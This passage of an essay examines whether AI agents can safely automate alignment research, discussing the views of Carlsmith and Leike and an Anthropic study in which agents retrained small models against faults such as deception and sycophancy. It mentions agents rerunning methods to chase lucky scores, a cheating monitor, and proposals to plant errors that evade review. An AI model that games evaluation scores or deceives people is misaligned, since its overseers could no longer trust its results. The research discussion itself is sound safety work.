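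One of their proposals for further research is "compactification", in which an agent would periodically replace a large body of research with a few new papers designed to contain what the old ones established. Another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new papers alone, and the new papers would be scored on how well it did. People could then read everything that matters. This might work well for removing repetition, but the score measures only faithfulness to the original research. If all the original papers share a false assumption, a version that preserves the assumption will score best.

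They also suggest an experiment like the ones with planted contradictions. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. This would at least show which kinds of error get past which kinds of review.

### Research that experiments can check

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) took a more hopeful view a year earlier. Carlsmith expects AI to do well at research that people can evaluate by experiment or by formal methods such as mathematical proof, because people have a good record of judging such work. Much alignment research is of this kind. Researchers can run experiments on a model at computer speed and inspect its internals far more easily than a neuroscientist can inspect a brain.

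He is less confident about what he calls conceptual research, where people can only think and argue about whether a result is right. Philosophy is his main example. He plans to have AI do a huge amount of experimental research first and use it to improve the methods for judging the rest. For instance, researchers could write philosophical arguments with subtle mistakes, find people who can't spot them, and test whether AI assistance helps. They could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields can reproduce them with the model's help.

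Carlsmith concedes that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this step, so he disagrees with them mainly about how hard it is. He is cautiously optimistic that people won't need major conceptual advances to build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. That AI could then help with the harder assessments of later systems. But if people misjudge the dependencies in the first assessment, they will hand the later ones to an AI they shouldn't have trusted.

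Jan Leike of Anthropic is hopeful for similar reasons. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he argues that people can measure progress in many areas of alignment research, and that models could repeat the most interesting experiments many times for more reliable results. He also admits that his team has made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks. Pfau, a co-author of Bowkis's, replied that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that this protection disappears when one model does all the work. Repeating an experiment reduces $e$, the chance of an error specific to one run, but $s$ does not change if the same model repeats it with the same assumptions.

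### Ten failures with benchmarks

The best evidence for the hopeful view so far is a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and sharing the results.

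Between three and five benchmarks measured each fault. The score for a benchmark was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the new training covered:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}.$$

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores 0, instead of the 40% an arithmetic mean would give, so agents can't succeed by improving only some of the measures.

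For all ten faults, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had not been told about. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models did better in almost every comparison.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The study acknowledges that this comparison was unfair. The human researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores.

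In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% for alignment in simulated audits, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full training. Sonnet 5 had been optimising the score on these audits, so 65% may overstate how well the training would work elsewhere.

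A monitor flagged only 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating, and none of them was among the methods reported as the best. In most of these cases, the agent had simply rerun the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

These results don't refute Bowkis and colleagues, because benchmarks were used to determine which methods worked. Chen and colleagues say that their findings may not apply to research that is hard to supervise. Anyone using the ten improvements in a safety assessment would still have to judge what the benchmarks show about real use, and whether they could all be misleading for the same reason. The simulated conversations in the main experiments are one possible source of shared error, because one Claude model conducted and graded them and another had developed the methods.

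The study's checks on general ability show how much can depend on reading results together. Under the winning methods, the models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each method still passed, because the check rejected only drops too large to be explained by chance, roughly 11 to 13 points. Someone who read only one of these results would have no strong reason to object. But if the methods had no effect and each score was equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 times.

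Even that calculation wrongly treats the ten cases as independent. They used only five models, and cases that shared a model also shared its original score. If that score was high by luck, every method tried on the model would look harmful. In the extreme case, there are only five independent results, and the chance is 1 in 32. The drop is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than ten independent results would be.

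Nearly all current evidence about alignment shares a more basic assumption, that what researchers learn from today's models will hold for much more capable ones. Irving, another of Bowkis's co-authors, told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that the AI companies' plans could work but that there is no strong argument that they will. He recalled a DeepMind model from around 2022 that mostly answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism in factual answers but readily wrote racist poems. Tests with factual questions could have missed this, however many the team ran. Irving allows that newer models may generalise better, but he doesn't think companies should rely on that as much as they do.
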